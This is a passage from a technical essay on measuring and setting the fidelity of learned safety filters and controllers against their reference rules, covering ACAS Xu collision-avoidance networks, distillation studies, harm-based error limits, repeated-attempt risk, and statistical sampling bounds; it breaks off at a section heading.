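Worst-slice agreement is the lowest agreement on any slice of the inputs. Dividing the ACAS Xu states by whether they need a manoeuvre gives a worst-slice agreement of 57.4 percent for the network, zero for the filter that never acts and 90 percent for the cautious filter. For a content filter, the slices might be topics, languages or message lengths. Unlike overall agreement, agreement within each slice doesn't change just because one slice becomes more common.

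The average over a slice can hide a failure confined to part of it, so the choice of slices matters a great deal. The manoeuvre slice, for example, combines four different turns. If strong left turns made up a tenth of it, a network could get every one of them wrong and lose only ten points.

Dividing the inputs more finely makes it more likely that some slice will score low by chance. Suppose a filter agrees with its rule on 90 percent of inputs in each of twenty slices, and a tester samples 50 inputs from each. The lowest of the twenty measured rates will probably be 82 percent or less. Testers should therefore define the slices before the test and report how many inputs each contains. They should also report the result for every slice, since the worst one may be rare or unimportant.

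### Disagreement weighted by cost

None of these measures asks how much harm a disagreement does. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built that into the measure itself. Their method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that controls a game or a machine, because a tree is easier to verify. The cost of the tree's choice F(s) in state s is

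ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s, F(s)).

Here V(s) is the total future reward if the original network stays in control, and Q(s, F(s)) is the total if the tree chooses one action and the network then takes over again. The loss is zero when the tree's choice is as good as the network's.

The total reward lost by using the tree in place of the network is exactly this measure averaged over the states that the tree's own decisions lead to, multiplied by the number of steps. Raw disagreement has no such link to performance, and can favour an imitator that earns nothing over one that earns nearly the full reward. Bastani and colleagues show this with a constructed task of T steps in which the original controller earns a reward of T. One imitator disagrees with the controller on a share of steps that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but earns nothing because it goes wrong where the whole reward is at stake. Another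 disagrees on a roughly constant share of steps as T grows, but loses only a fraction of one unit of reward.

The scores in the ACAS Xu tables are expected costs, so this calculation can use them directly. The expected cost added by a disagreement is the score of the network's advisory minus the lowest score available. The first network departs from its table on 42.6 percent of manoeuvre states. These disagreements may include some grave errors as well as many near-ties between advisories, where the wrong choice does little harm.

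A written policy doesn't include these numbers, so its owner has to set them. Suppose a missed manoeuvre is 20 times as bad as a needless one. The last row of this table gives the total harm, counting each needless manoeuvre as one unit.

| Measure | ACAS Xu network | Never acts | Cautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95.7% | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Manoeuvres missed | 42.6% | 100% | 10.0% |
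| Needless manoeuvres | 2.2% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Worst-slice agreement | 57.4% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Weighted cost | 4,473 | 10,000 | 1,596 |

The cautious filter has the lowest raw agreement but also by far the lowest weighted error. The exact weight hardly matters here, because the cautious filter has a lower weighted error than the network whenever a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. Finding the weight at which a decision would change is often easier than agreeing on the weight itself.

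A weighted total can still mislead. If the weights come from the reference rule, they repeat its mistakes, so missing a danger that the rule underrates will add too little to the total. A total can also combine one disastrous error with thousands of trivial ones. It should therefore be reported alongside the two error rates.

Weighting errors by their consequences is useful in training as well. VIPER shows the tree more examples of states where a wrong action would do more harm. The resulting trees play a version of Pong perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth the size of trees trained without the weighting. A small filter has limited capacity, so it makes sense to use it on the states where errors matter most.

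### Distance between scores

Many filters and rules produce a score before they produce a verdict, and a builder can compare the scores directly. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the rule gives a probability p of blocking an input and the filter gives q, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

averaged over the inputs. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, also use a symmetric version called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities, and a count of differences in how the models rank the possible answers.

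A network's scores can be closer to the table's than another network's are, even though it disagrees with more of the table's verdicts. Suppose the ACAS Xu network and its table each gave a probability of turning, with a threshold of 0.5. If one gave 0.51 and the other 0.49 in all 426 states where their verdicts differ, and their scores matched exactly everywhere else, the average divergence would be about 0.00003. Now suppose another network gave the right verdict in all 10,000 states, but gave 0.55 in the 500 manoeuvre states where the table gave 0.99. Its average divergence would be about 800 times larger.

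Scores show how close a filter's decision is to changing, which matters if someone later moves the threshold or another program uses the score. But correlation between scores is a weak guarantee of agreement. Yu and colleagues ran their driving rule on true maps and on maps predicted from camera images, and compared how much clearance from the edge of the drivable area each gave. The two sets of clearances had a correlation of 0.895, but they differed by an average of 0.502 metres, more than the 0.4 metres at or below which the system raises an alarm. Yu and colleagues therefore use the clearances to compare paths on the same map, where some of the error is shared, and do not treat them as proof that a path is safe.

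For filters that write explanations, similarity between texts is an even less direct measure of disagreement. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) distinguishes text similarity from policy disagreement, the rate at which a fixed evaluator gives two models' responses different policy labels. How closely a student model's wording matches its teacher's does not establish whether it preserves the teacher's safety decisions.

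### Why students fail to match their teachers

Research on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, suggests that a filter's small size is often not the main obstacle to fidelity. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to imitate teachers with exactly the same architecture, so each student could in principle have become a perfect copy. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, students and teachers agreed on fewer than 80 percent of new images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic training images.

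A student trained with few synthetic images was more accurate than its teacher, which a perfect copy could not have been. Adding more images brought the student's answers closer to the teacher's but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and more accurate than a single student, closer imitation slightly improved the student's accuracy.

Stanton and colleagues traced the failure largely to the training process. In a simpler experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79 percent of its training images after the usual 300 passes, and on 83 percent after 5,000. When they started the student's weights close enough to the teacher's finished weights, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent, which showed that a faithful solution existed but ordinary training had not found it. A builder whose filter doesn't match its rule closely enough therefore can't assume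 that a larger model will fix the problem.

As a control, they also trained students on a different, independent teacher, because two accurate models agree on many inputs simply by both being right. A model with 95 percent accuracy must agree with one of 75 percent accuracy on at least 70 percent of inputs, even if neither has learned from the other. The control students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. A filter builder can run a similar check by training one model on the rule's verdicts and another on independently labelled examples, then comparing how well each matches the rule.

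Three studies from 2025 complicate the finding that fidelity and performance don't always go together. In one, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on only a fraction of the teacher's data. With a tenth of the data for the same 100-class task, learning from the teacher's probabilities raised accuracy from about 35 to 61 percent. Agreement with the teacher was never perfect, but the students that gained most in agreement also tended to gain most in accuracy. Close imitation therefore seems most valuable when labelled examples are scarce, as they often are for a new safety policy.

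Results for language models were less favourable to imitation. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation usually helped the smaller students, but agreement with the teacher did not correlate significantly with a student's performance on 12 of the 14 mathematical and commonsense test sets, and correlated negatively on the other two. Students that performed well did not necessarily reproduce the teacher's reasoning, so if a filter has to cite the clause it applies, its citations need to be tested separately.

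Mason-Williams and colleagues studied which of the teacher's answers a student picks up. They trained more than 4,000 models, including controls that learned from uninformative targets or trained independently of the teacher. The teacher often had little influence. When its influence was substantial, the student's agreement with it rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. Part of this imbalance is expected because independently trained models already agree on most of the easy, correct answers, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there. Still, the students were learning the teacher's mistakes, and the imbalance grew as training relied more on the teacher.

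The benefits of distillation can outweigh the mistakes a student inherits from its teacher. In a study of particle-physics classifiers, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 teacher-student pairs and removed many more mistakes than it added. But on some inputs where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's errors.

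### Corrections and errors

These results support an argument against demanding high fidelity. A filter that departs from an imperfect reference may be correcting it, as DistilBERT did when it blocked harmful prompts that its teacher missed. Craven and Shavlik's promoter results include such corrections too. The network was wrong on 9.4 percent of examples, the tree was wrong on 12.4 percent, and they disagreed on 14.3 percent. Because there are only two possible answers, the formula used earlier for filters and judges implies that both were wrong on about 3.8 percent. The tree therefore corrected more than half of the network's errors, on about 5.6 percent of examples, but introduced new errors on about 8.6 percent.

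The argument is weaker when the reference is the formal specification, as the ACAS Xu table is. Someone who believes a network improves on the table needs evidence from outside the table, such as the simulated encounters described earlier.

A safety reviewer who has only the filter's and the policy's verdicts cannot tell where the filter corrected the policy and where it made an error. The size of the disagreement is little help. *DiffGate* (2026) compared a small language model with a larger teacher on mathematics and programming problems. On mathematics, average disagreement with the teacher was almost the same for right and wrong answers. On programming, disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. The reviewer needs new reference verdicts, preferably from people who do not know which verdict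 came from the filter.

Yu and colleagues could use NAVSIM's official evaluator for this purpose. When they let their rule replace the planner's chosen path, it removed a serious safety failure in 53 scenes and introduced one in 9. Reporting both numbers is much more informative than reporting a net gain of 44. Overall performance is also a poor guide to individual decisions. In the same study, a learned model given the same maps performed almost identically to the geometric rule on average, yet the two chose different paths in 16.6 percent of scenes.

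Rechecking only the disagreements would bias the result, because it can only raise the agreement score. In medical testing, this practice is called discrepant resolution: a laboratory rechecks the samples on which a new test and the reference differ, then revises the results. The FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* emphasizes the problems with it. In the ACAS Xu example, suppose the table were a fallible judge and reviewers sided with the filter on 126 of the 426 disagreements. Agreement would appear to rise from 95.7 to 97.0 percent. But if filter and judge were both wrong on 2 percent of the other 9,574 states, about 190 errors would remain undetected. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the cases on which filter and judge agree.

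### A minimum report

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should not treat a student's retained score as sufficient evidence of success, and should report the losses that matter for its intended use. For a safety filter, a report should contain at least the following:

- The version of the rule, the source of the reference verdicts, how the testers chose the inputs, and the share of those inputs that the rule blocks.
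- The count for every combination of filter verdict and reference verdict at the threshold used in deployment. With more than two verdicts, this means the full table, so that a left turn in place of a right turn remains visible.
- The missed-violation rate and the false-block rate, each with the number of inputs behind it, and precision.
- The same figures for a filter that allows everything.
- Both error rates on every slice named before the test, with the number of inputs in each.
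- The cost assigned to each kind of error and who set it, or the range of costs over which the decision to use the filter would stay the same.
- Fresh verdicts on random samples of both disagreements and agreements, showing how many departures were corrections, how many were errors, and how often filter and reference were wrong together.

Readers can calculate raw agreement and kappa from the counts, so a report doesn't need to include them. If the threshold may change or another system will use the filter's scores, the report should also give error rates at several thresholds.

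## Setting the level of fidelity the use requires

A fidelity requirement is easier to defend if it is based on what the filter's errors will do in use, rather than on a figure like 99 or 99.9 percent agreement, which builders sometimes choose because it sounds strict. The requirement usually consists of a maximum miss rate and a maximum false-block rate. The miss rate, written q below, is the share of inputs the rule would block that the filter allows, or one minus recall.

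### Working back from harm

Suppose a service handles N exchanges a year, a share v of them violate the policy, and each missed violation costs c on average. The expected yearly loss from misses is

N × v × q × c.

If the service's owner can accept a loss of at most B a year, the miss rate has to satisfy

q ≤ B / (N × v × c).

Suppose a hypothetical service handles a million exchanges a day and one in 100,000 is a violation, for a total of 3,650 violations a year. If a missed violation costs $10,000 on average and the owner accepts a yearly loss of $500,000, the filter can miss at most 50 violations a year. The share it misses, q, can therefore be at most 1.37 percent.

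The cost c should be the expected cost of a violation that gets past this filter, taking any other safeguards into account. If the chatbot behind the filter refuses half of the violations that reach it, c is roughly halved and the permitted miss rate doubles. The frequency v is harder to estimate, because a service mostly knows about the violations it has caught. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the permitted miss rate would fall to 0.14 percent. An owner who is unsure of v should use a high estimate.

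An average cost can also hide which violations do the most harm. Suppose the average is $10,000 because one violation in a hundred costs $1 million and the rest cost almost nothing. The 1.37 percent limit then matters only for the costly class, because catching more of the others would save very little. With about 36 costly violations a year, a filter at that limit would miss about one every two years on average, and the chance of missing at least one in a given year would be about 40 percent. An owner who could not survive a million-dollar loss should limit that chance instead of the average cost. Keeping it to 5 percent would require a miss rate of about 0.14 percent on the costly class.

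This calculation covers only the loss from copying the rule imperfectly. Harmful inputs that the rule itself allows cause further loss, and comparing the two losses can show whether more fidelity is worth pursuing. In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues counted 1,472 near mid-air collisions with the updated ACAS Xu table and 1,451 with the final version of the networks that imitate it. Imitation therefore added no measurable collision risk on average in those encounters, and closer imitation could not have reduced the risk by much.

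### Repeated attempts

Someone who wants a forbidden answer can try more than once. If each attempt passes the filter with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a filter misses 5.2 percent of violations, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is 41 percent after 10 attempts and 93 percent after 50.

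| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 41% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 10% | 88% |

To find the required miss rate, the builder chooses a number of attempts k and a tolerable chance of success P, and solves for q:

q ≤ 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k).

To keep the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts under 10 percent, the filter needs a miss rate of about 0.21 percent. When the allowed chance P is small, the required miss rate q is close to P divided by the number of attempts k. No achievable miss rate is low enough for unlimited attempts, which is a reason to limit them. If the service suspends an account after three blocks, a person with one account has only a 15 percent chance of getting past a filter with a 5.2 percent miss rate. The benefit disappears if that person can easily open more accounts.

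The builder also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. At a miss rate of 5.2 percent, someone who needs five separate forbidden answers and makes 50 attempts will get them about 12 percent of the time. If one answer is enough to do the damage and whoever gets it can publish it, k is the number of attempts by all users combined.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. A filter that always gives the same text the same verdict will block every later copy of a message it has blocked. Misses may also cluster by topic. If a filter missed everything on 5.2 percent of topics and nothing on the others, a person who kept to one randomly chosen topic would have a 5.2 percent chance of success, however often they tried. In general, if the miss rate varies from person to person but stays fixed for each, the average chance of success is lower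 than the formula gives.

A determined attacker, by contrast, can get through more often than the formula predicts. The attacker learns something from each refusal about what the filter blocks, so later attempts may be more likely to pass. They may also start from methods that have worked elsewhere. Their miss rate per attempt can then be far above the 5.2 percent measured on ordinary violations, and the formula understates the risk even for small k. The formula is best used to reject filters. A filter that fails this calculation with its ordinary miss rate is very unlikely to hold up against people who learn as they go, but one that passes still needs testing by skilled attackers.

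### False blocks

When violations are rare, the limit on false blocks must be tighter than the limit on missed violations. Suppose again that one exchange in 100,000 is a violation, and that the filter wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of the rest. In 100,000 exchanges, it makes about 50 false blocks and at most one correct block, so at most about 2 percent of its blocks are correct.

Raising recall can barely change that figure, because there is only one violation to catch. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent, or one exchange in 100,000. Sharma and colleagues reported that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points with Anthropic's classifiers. If violations were equally rare there, that rise would mean about one correct block in 380.

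Whether it is acceptable for only 2 percent of blocks to be correct depends on what happens after a block. If the chatbot just declines to answer, a person who sends 20 messages a day is wrongly refused once every 100 days on average. Many services could accept that. But false blocks are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. A toxicologist or a nurse may write messages that resemble violations all day, so the false-block rate for such groups needs its own limit. If a block can lead to a suspended account or a report to the police, the filter should not trigger either one without a further check.

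The relative cost of the two errors gives a threshold. Let p be the probability that a particular input is a violation. Blocking it is worthwhile if the expected harm of allowing it exceeds the expected harm of blocking it, which happens when

p > (cost of a false block) / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false block, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being a violation. In the example above, blocking is worthwhile on average if a miss is more than about 50 times as harmful as a false block. But the threshold can still be badly placed, because the blocked inputs nearest to it are the least likely to be violations.

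The builder now has an upper limit for each kind of error and can check whether any threshold stays within both. If none does, moving the threshold will only trade one kind of error for the other. The builder then needs a better filter, a second check on the blocked inputs, or a use in which false blocks do less harm.

### When a proof sets the requirement

An engineer can derive the required fidelity from a proof when the original controller is designed, as controllers often are, to tolerate disturbances of limited size, such as gusts of wind. If a network imitates the controller, its error can be treated as one more disturbance. When the controller calls for a thrust of 10 newtons and the network commands 11, the machine behaves as if the controller had commanded 10 and a disturbance had added 1. If the controller is designed to keep the machine safe under any added push of up to ε, the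 machine therefore stays safe when the network replaces the controller, provided that the network's error never exceeds ε.

Alsmeier and colleagues build the tolerance into the controller's planning. A wrong command shifts the machine's next state slightly, and the shift can grow at each later step. Let M be the most that a unit change in the command can shift the next state, and G the most by which a gap between two states can multiply in one step. After n steps, the gap between the planned path and the real one is at most

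M × ε × (Gⁿ − 1) / (G − 1).

The controller plans paths far enough inside every limit that the real path stays within the limits even if the network makes its largest permitted error at every step.

This margin narrows the range of states the controller can use. In a simulated drone that moves only up and down, Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an error of 3 newtons, a twentieth of the full thrust range. G was 1.05 and M was 0.05. By the end of a 30-step plan, the margin had removed 31 percent of the usable altitude range and 37 percent of the usable speed range. A larger ε would remove more, and a large enough ε would leave the controller with no acceptable plan. The required fidelity is thus set by the largest ε that still lets the controller do its job.

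A requirement of this kind applies to every state the machine can reach. If the error is below ε in 99.9 percent of states, the proof still fails in the other 0.1 percent. Alsmeier and colleagues meet this requirement for their chemical reactor with the spacing calculation described earlier, which limits the error between labelled states. In 16,000 further control steps, the largest error they saw was 0.00086, against a permitted 0.05, and the reactor never left its limits. However, the controller's output can change character abruptly at certain boundaries, and each state needs a labelled neighbour on its own side of any such boundary. Close spacing alone does not ensure this, so the guarantee still has a gap.

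In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) object to an early design that, like the reactor's, sets its margins from worst-case growth. The error it permits is often too small for a network to achieve. More refined designs permit larger errors, but the network must still keep its error within a small limit everywhere, which is hard for large systems.

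In simulation, the reactor network's error stayed almost 60 times below its limit, and the main difficulty was proving that accuracy, which required 6.4 million runs of the original controller. If the reactor could tolerate only half the error, and the allowance for error at the labelled states stayed the same, those states would have to be 2.7 times closer together. In four dimensions, that would take about 50 times as many runs, or more than 300 million. Engineers can instead estimate the error from random trial runs, but then some probability of a faulty command remains.

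Hose and colleagues propose an alternative that makes safety independent of fidelity. Their network outputs a plan, a whole sequence of commands instead of only the next one. Before the machine acts, a program simulates the plan and checks that the machine would stay within its limits and end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep it safe. The program also keeps a fallback, made up of the unused part of the last accepted plan followed by one step of the backup controller. It uses the network's plan only if the plan passes the check and scores at least as well as the fallback on the control objective.

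If the machine starts with a safe plan, it will always have one, because each accepted plan is safe to its end and the backup controller can extend it by a step. This holds however bad the network is. A poor network only makes the program use the fallback more often and the machine perform less well. In two simulated systems, the method ran between ten and ten thousand times faster than solving the optimisation problem at each step. Without the check, the same kind of network led to violations of the limits.

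The check depends on an accurate model of the machine, and the basic proof assumes that nothing outside the model disturbs the machine. The check also relies on simulating a plan, which takes much less computation than finding one. Text filters lack this advantage because a program can only check whether a message violates a written policy by judging the message, which is the task the filter was built to avoid.

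Didier and colleagues proved a guarantee that falls between these two. If the network's error is small enough, a car using their approximate filter will return from outside its limits to somewhere near the safe region, and how near depends on the size of the error. An engineer can therefore choose the fidelity by deciding how far outside the safe region the car may remain.

### Collisions with the compressed ACAS Xu

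The ACAS Xu networks came with no such proof. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) looked for encounters in which the networks fail. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. These conditions favour the system, so if it fails under them, it can hardly be considered safe under harder ones.

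Bak and Tran worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They divided all such states into about 1.27 million groups. From each group they stepped back one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads there. If the search reached a point more than 60,760 feet out, where the system has not yet begun to act, it had found a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision. They rounded the networks' inputs to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed each suspected failure on the original networks without rounding.

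They found confirmed failures in less than a minute. In one, an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second approaches an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the two still pass within 310 feet. Another failure is more troubling because the aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path and would have been safe flying straight. The networks turn it back into the path, and the two come within 254 feet.

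Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, averaging 17 near-collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, most batches contained none. In the 150 million equal-altitude encounters, no aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second had a near-collision, but the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

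Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the networks but not with the original table, so these failures do not show that the networks copied the table badly. The table may fail in them too. In the first encounter, the table could not have acted sooner if it covers the same range, but it might have ordered a sharper turn. In the second, the fatal turn could be a copying error or a faithful copy of a bad advisory.

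There is reason to doubt the tables themselves. Boniol and colleagues found that they violate some expected properties, though those properties concern single advisories, not collisions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) discusses cases in the wider ACAS X family where the system's actual advisory conflicts with the paper's theorem about which advisories are safe. Julian and colleagues' simulations of the table produced 1,472 near-collisions, although those encounters included sensor noise.

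Anyone with the matching version of the table could replay Bak and Tran's published starting positions to check whether the table also leads to collisions. If it avoids them, a more faithful network would too. If it doesn't, more fidelity won't help and the rule has to change.

### Exact agreement, a statistical level or a safe system

Engineers and researchers disagree about how closely a learned filter must match the rule it replaces, and some hold that it must agree everywhere. Christensen and colleagues argue that it must because the table is the formal specification. Once the replacement matches every entry, the developer has checked every requirement, and nobody needs to argue about which errors are tolerable. No finite sample of tests can give the same assurance over a large space of inputs, and one wrong advisory can steer an aircraft towards another.

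An exact replacement can also run quickly. Boniol and colleagues checked the program built from their branching diagrams against every entry of the table. On four small embedded boards, the program took between 3 and 7 microseconds on average, while the networks took between 72 and 514. Another way to achieve exactness is to keep the network and store the table's answer wherever the two differ, an arrangement called a Safety Net.

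But exact agreement makes sense only where a computer can list all the rule's decisions, and it is only as good as the rule. Boniol and colleagues themselves ask whether correct behavior is defined by the table or by the broader expectations that the table sometimes violates. If the table caused the near-collision in the second of Bak and Tran's encounters, an exact copy will cause it too.

Those who accept a statistical level of fidelity, if it is justified, can argue that a written policy often gives the filter nothing exact to match, and that closer agreement with the labels eventually means copying the labellers' mistakes. Harm from a content filter also tends to add up over many separate decisions, so the error rate multiplied by the harm per error describes it fairly well. A service that allowed no misses would have to block almost everything.

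The weakness of this position is that a rate describes only the inputs used to measure it. Bak and Tran make a related criticism of the usual evaluation of collision avoidance systems, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it. A statistical level therefore needs separate limits for the most harmful classes of error and a search for failures that random samples would miss.

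On the third view, agreement with the rule matters only as a means to a safe system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) provides the best evidence for this view. Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, one that orders climbs and descents and one that orders turns. For the first, neural networks totalling 103 kilobytes replaced a 1.22-gigabyte table and matched its advisory only 94.9 percent of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer then calculated every way an encounter could unfold, given limits on how sharply each aircraft can manoeuvre, and proved that none ends in a near-collision. A requirement of 99 percent agreement would have ruled out a system that was provably safe under those assumptions.

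Loosening the limits on the aircraft's movements made the proof fail. Adjusting the costs attached to the advisories could restore it, but this changes the logic instead of copying it more closely. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that fidelity is the goal.

A builder who relies on a safety proof has to make sure that the aircraft stays within the conditions the proof assumes. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the speeds of the two aircraft in the turning system at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of the ACAS Xu networks safe at those speeds and found collisions only when they let the speeds vary. Similarly, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that one group proved a network version of the vertical system correct and another proved it incorrect, each in special cases.

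The whole-system view is right in principle, because nobody wants fidelity for its own sake. But it works only where someone can model the consequences of a verdict, as engineers can for aircraft and reactors. No comparable model exists of what a person does with a chatbot's answer, so the realistic choice for a text filter is a statistical level of fidelity derived from the harm that errors could cause. Where the rule is a finite table, exact agreement is now so easy to achieve that there is rarely a reason to accept less, but the table itself still needs to be tested in the whole system.

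### What regulators ask for

Regulators have so far asked for evidence about errors more often than they have set a permitted rate. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on certifying systems that use machine learning, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued initial guidance of its own. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, EASA's paper adds steps for training and checking a model to the usual development process and sets objectives for "learning assurance". Three of the demands bear directly on fidelity:

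- The developer must give a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on those used to develop it.
- The developer must verify the model against its requirements, as laid down in a formal specification.
- The developer must show that the model behaves stably across all the conditions in which it is meant to operate, including rare and extreme ones.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives. They are less clear about whether the objectives require exact agreement. In one place they say that EASA's guidelines require fully correct outputs over the whole grid, and in another that the built-in protection of a Safety Net exceeds the requirements. The second reading seems more plausible, because the objectives call for a numerical limit on errors, which would make little sense if no errors were allowed. Exact agreement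 would meet the objectives, but a developer may also be able to meet them with a proven limit on errors and evidence that the remaining ones are harmless.

Online services in the European Union face a lighter duty. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires providers that moderate content to publish a report at least once a year, with exemptions for small firms. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and their possible rate of error. The article sets no maximum error rate and no method for measuring it.

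Accuracy alone is almost useless for judging a filter when violations are as rare as one exchange in 100,000. A filter with a false-block rate of 0.05 percent would be 99.95 percent accurate, and one that blocked nothing would be 99.999 percent accurate.

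## Estimating disagreement from samples

Once a service's owner has set limits on a filter's errors, someone has to show that the filter meets them, usually by comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts on a small sample of inputs. The standard methods assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs the filter receives in use. They also assume that the reference verdicts are correct, but wrong ones add an error that a larger sample does not remove.

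### The exact binomial bound

The tester first freezes the filter, its threshold and the version of the rule, then draws n inputs at random and counts the k on which filter and rule disagree. The draws should be independent. Twenty messages from one conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to take one message from each conversation. If the true disagreement rate is d, the probability of seeing k or fewer disagreements is

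P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) dⁱ (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of d at which this probability falls to 5 percent. At any higher rate, so few disagreements would turn up less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The more familiar bell-curve approximation breaks down when k is small, and at k = 0 it gives a margin of error of zero.

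A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end. Sandoval and Topcu, for example, tested a monitor meant to raise an alarm when a filter's traffic changes. It raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs on unchanged traffic, a rate of 15.6 percent, with an interval of 8.8 to 24.7 percent.

When the test finds no disagreement, the formula reduces to (1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Each disagreement found raises it:

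| Disagreements found | 95% upper bound | Verdicts needed to show at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a tester plans for 30,000 verdicts, finds one disagreement, and continues to 47,000 hoping to find no more. That gives the filter two chances to pass, so a filter exactly at the limit passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

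A good filter can also fail the test. One that disagrees with its rule on 1 input in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 inputs without a disagreement. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the chance of passing "availability" and shows how to calculate it in advance. The tester finds the largest number of errors a filter can make and still pass, then calculates the chance that a filter with the expected error rate will make no more than that.

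The examples concern systems that act only when they are confident, such as a moderator that blocks a comment or leaves it to a person. Suppose the limit on wrong actions is 10 percent and the true error rate is 5 percent. Then 179 labelled actions are needed for an 80 percent chance of passing. If 50 groups, such as policy categories, each need a guarantee and all 50 must hold together, each group needs 450. The sample size depends far more on how close the true error rate is to the limit than on the number of groups. If the true error rate is 9 percent, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 labelled actions.

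Priye and colleagues also measured how much traffic real systems could handle under such guarantees, using test data from the same distribution as the calibration data. A simple classifier of news-site comments could act on 97 percent of them with one overall guarantee of 90 percent precision, and on 85 percent when five groups each needed their own guarantee. A language model choosing which software tools to call could act on only 17 percent of requests with one guarantee and 9 percent with four. Lowering the required precision to 70 percent raised those figures to 100 and 84 percent. Each result comes from a single trained model, so another model could have quite different limits.

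### Why missed violations are hard to count

Suppose a filter screens a million exchanges and blocks 1,000. Reviewers check all the blocked ones and find that 900 are violations, so precision is 90 percent. They then audit a random sample of 3,000 of the 999,000 allowed exchanges and find no violations.

The upper bound on the violation rate among allowed exchanges is 0.0998 percent, which permits about 997 missed violations in 999,000 exchanges. The audit therefore shows only that recall is at least 900 / (900 + 997), or about 47 percent.

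Showing a recall of at least 90 percent would require ruling out more than 100 misses, which takes about 30,000 labeled exchanges with no violations among them. A filter that had missed 50 violations, for a recall of 95 percent, would pass that audit only 22 percent of the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80 percent would take an audit of about 194,000 exchanges that allows up to 12 violations.

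Testing the filter on a collection of known violations takes much less work. If the filter blocks all of 59 known violations, its miss rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. If it blocks all of 299, its miss rate is below 1 percent with the same confidence. But these results hold only for violations like those in the collection. If the service found them through user reports or the filter itself, the collection leaves out violations that nobody noticed, and the filter may well do worse on those.

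### Spending labels where violations are likely

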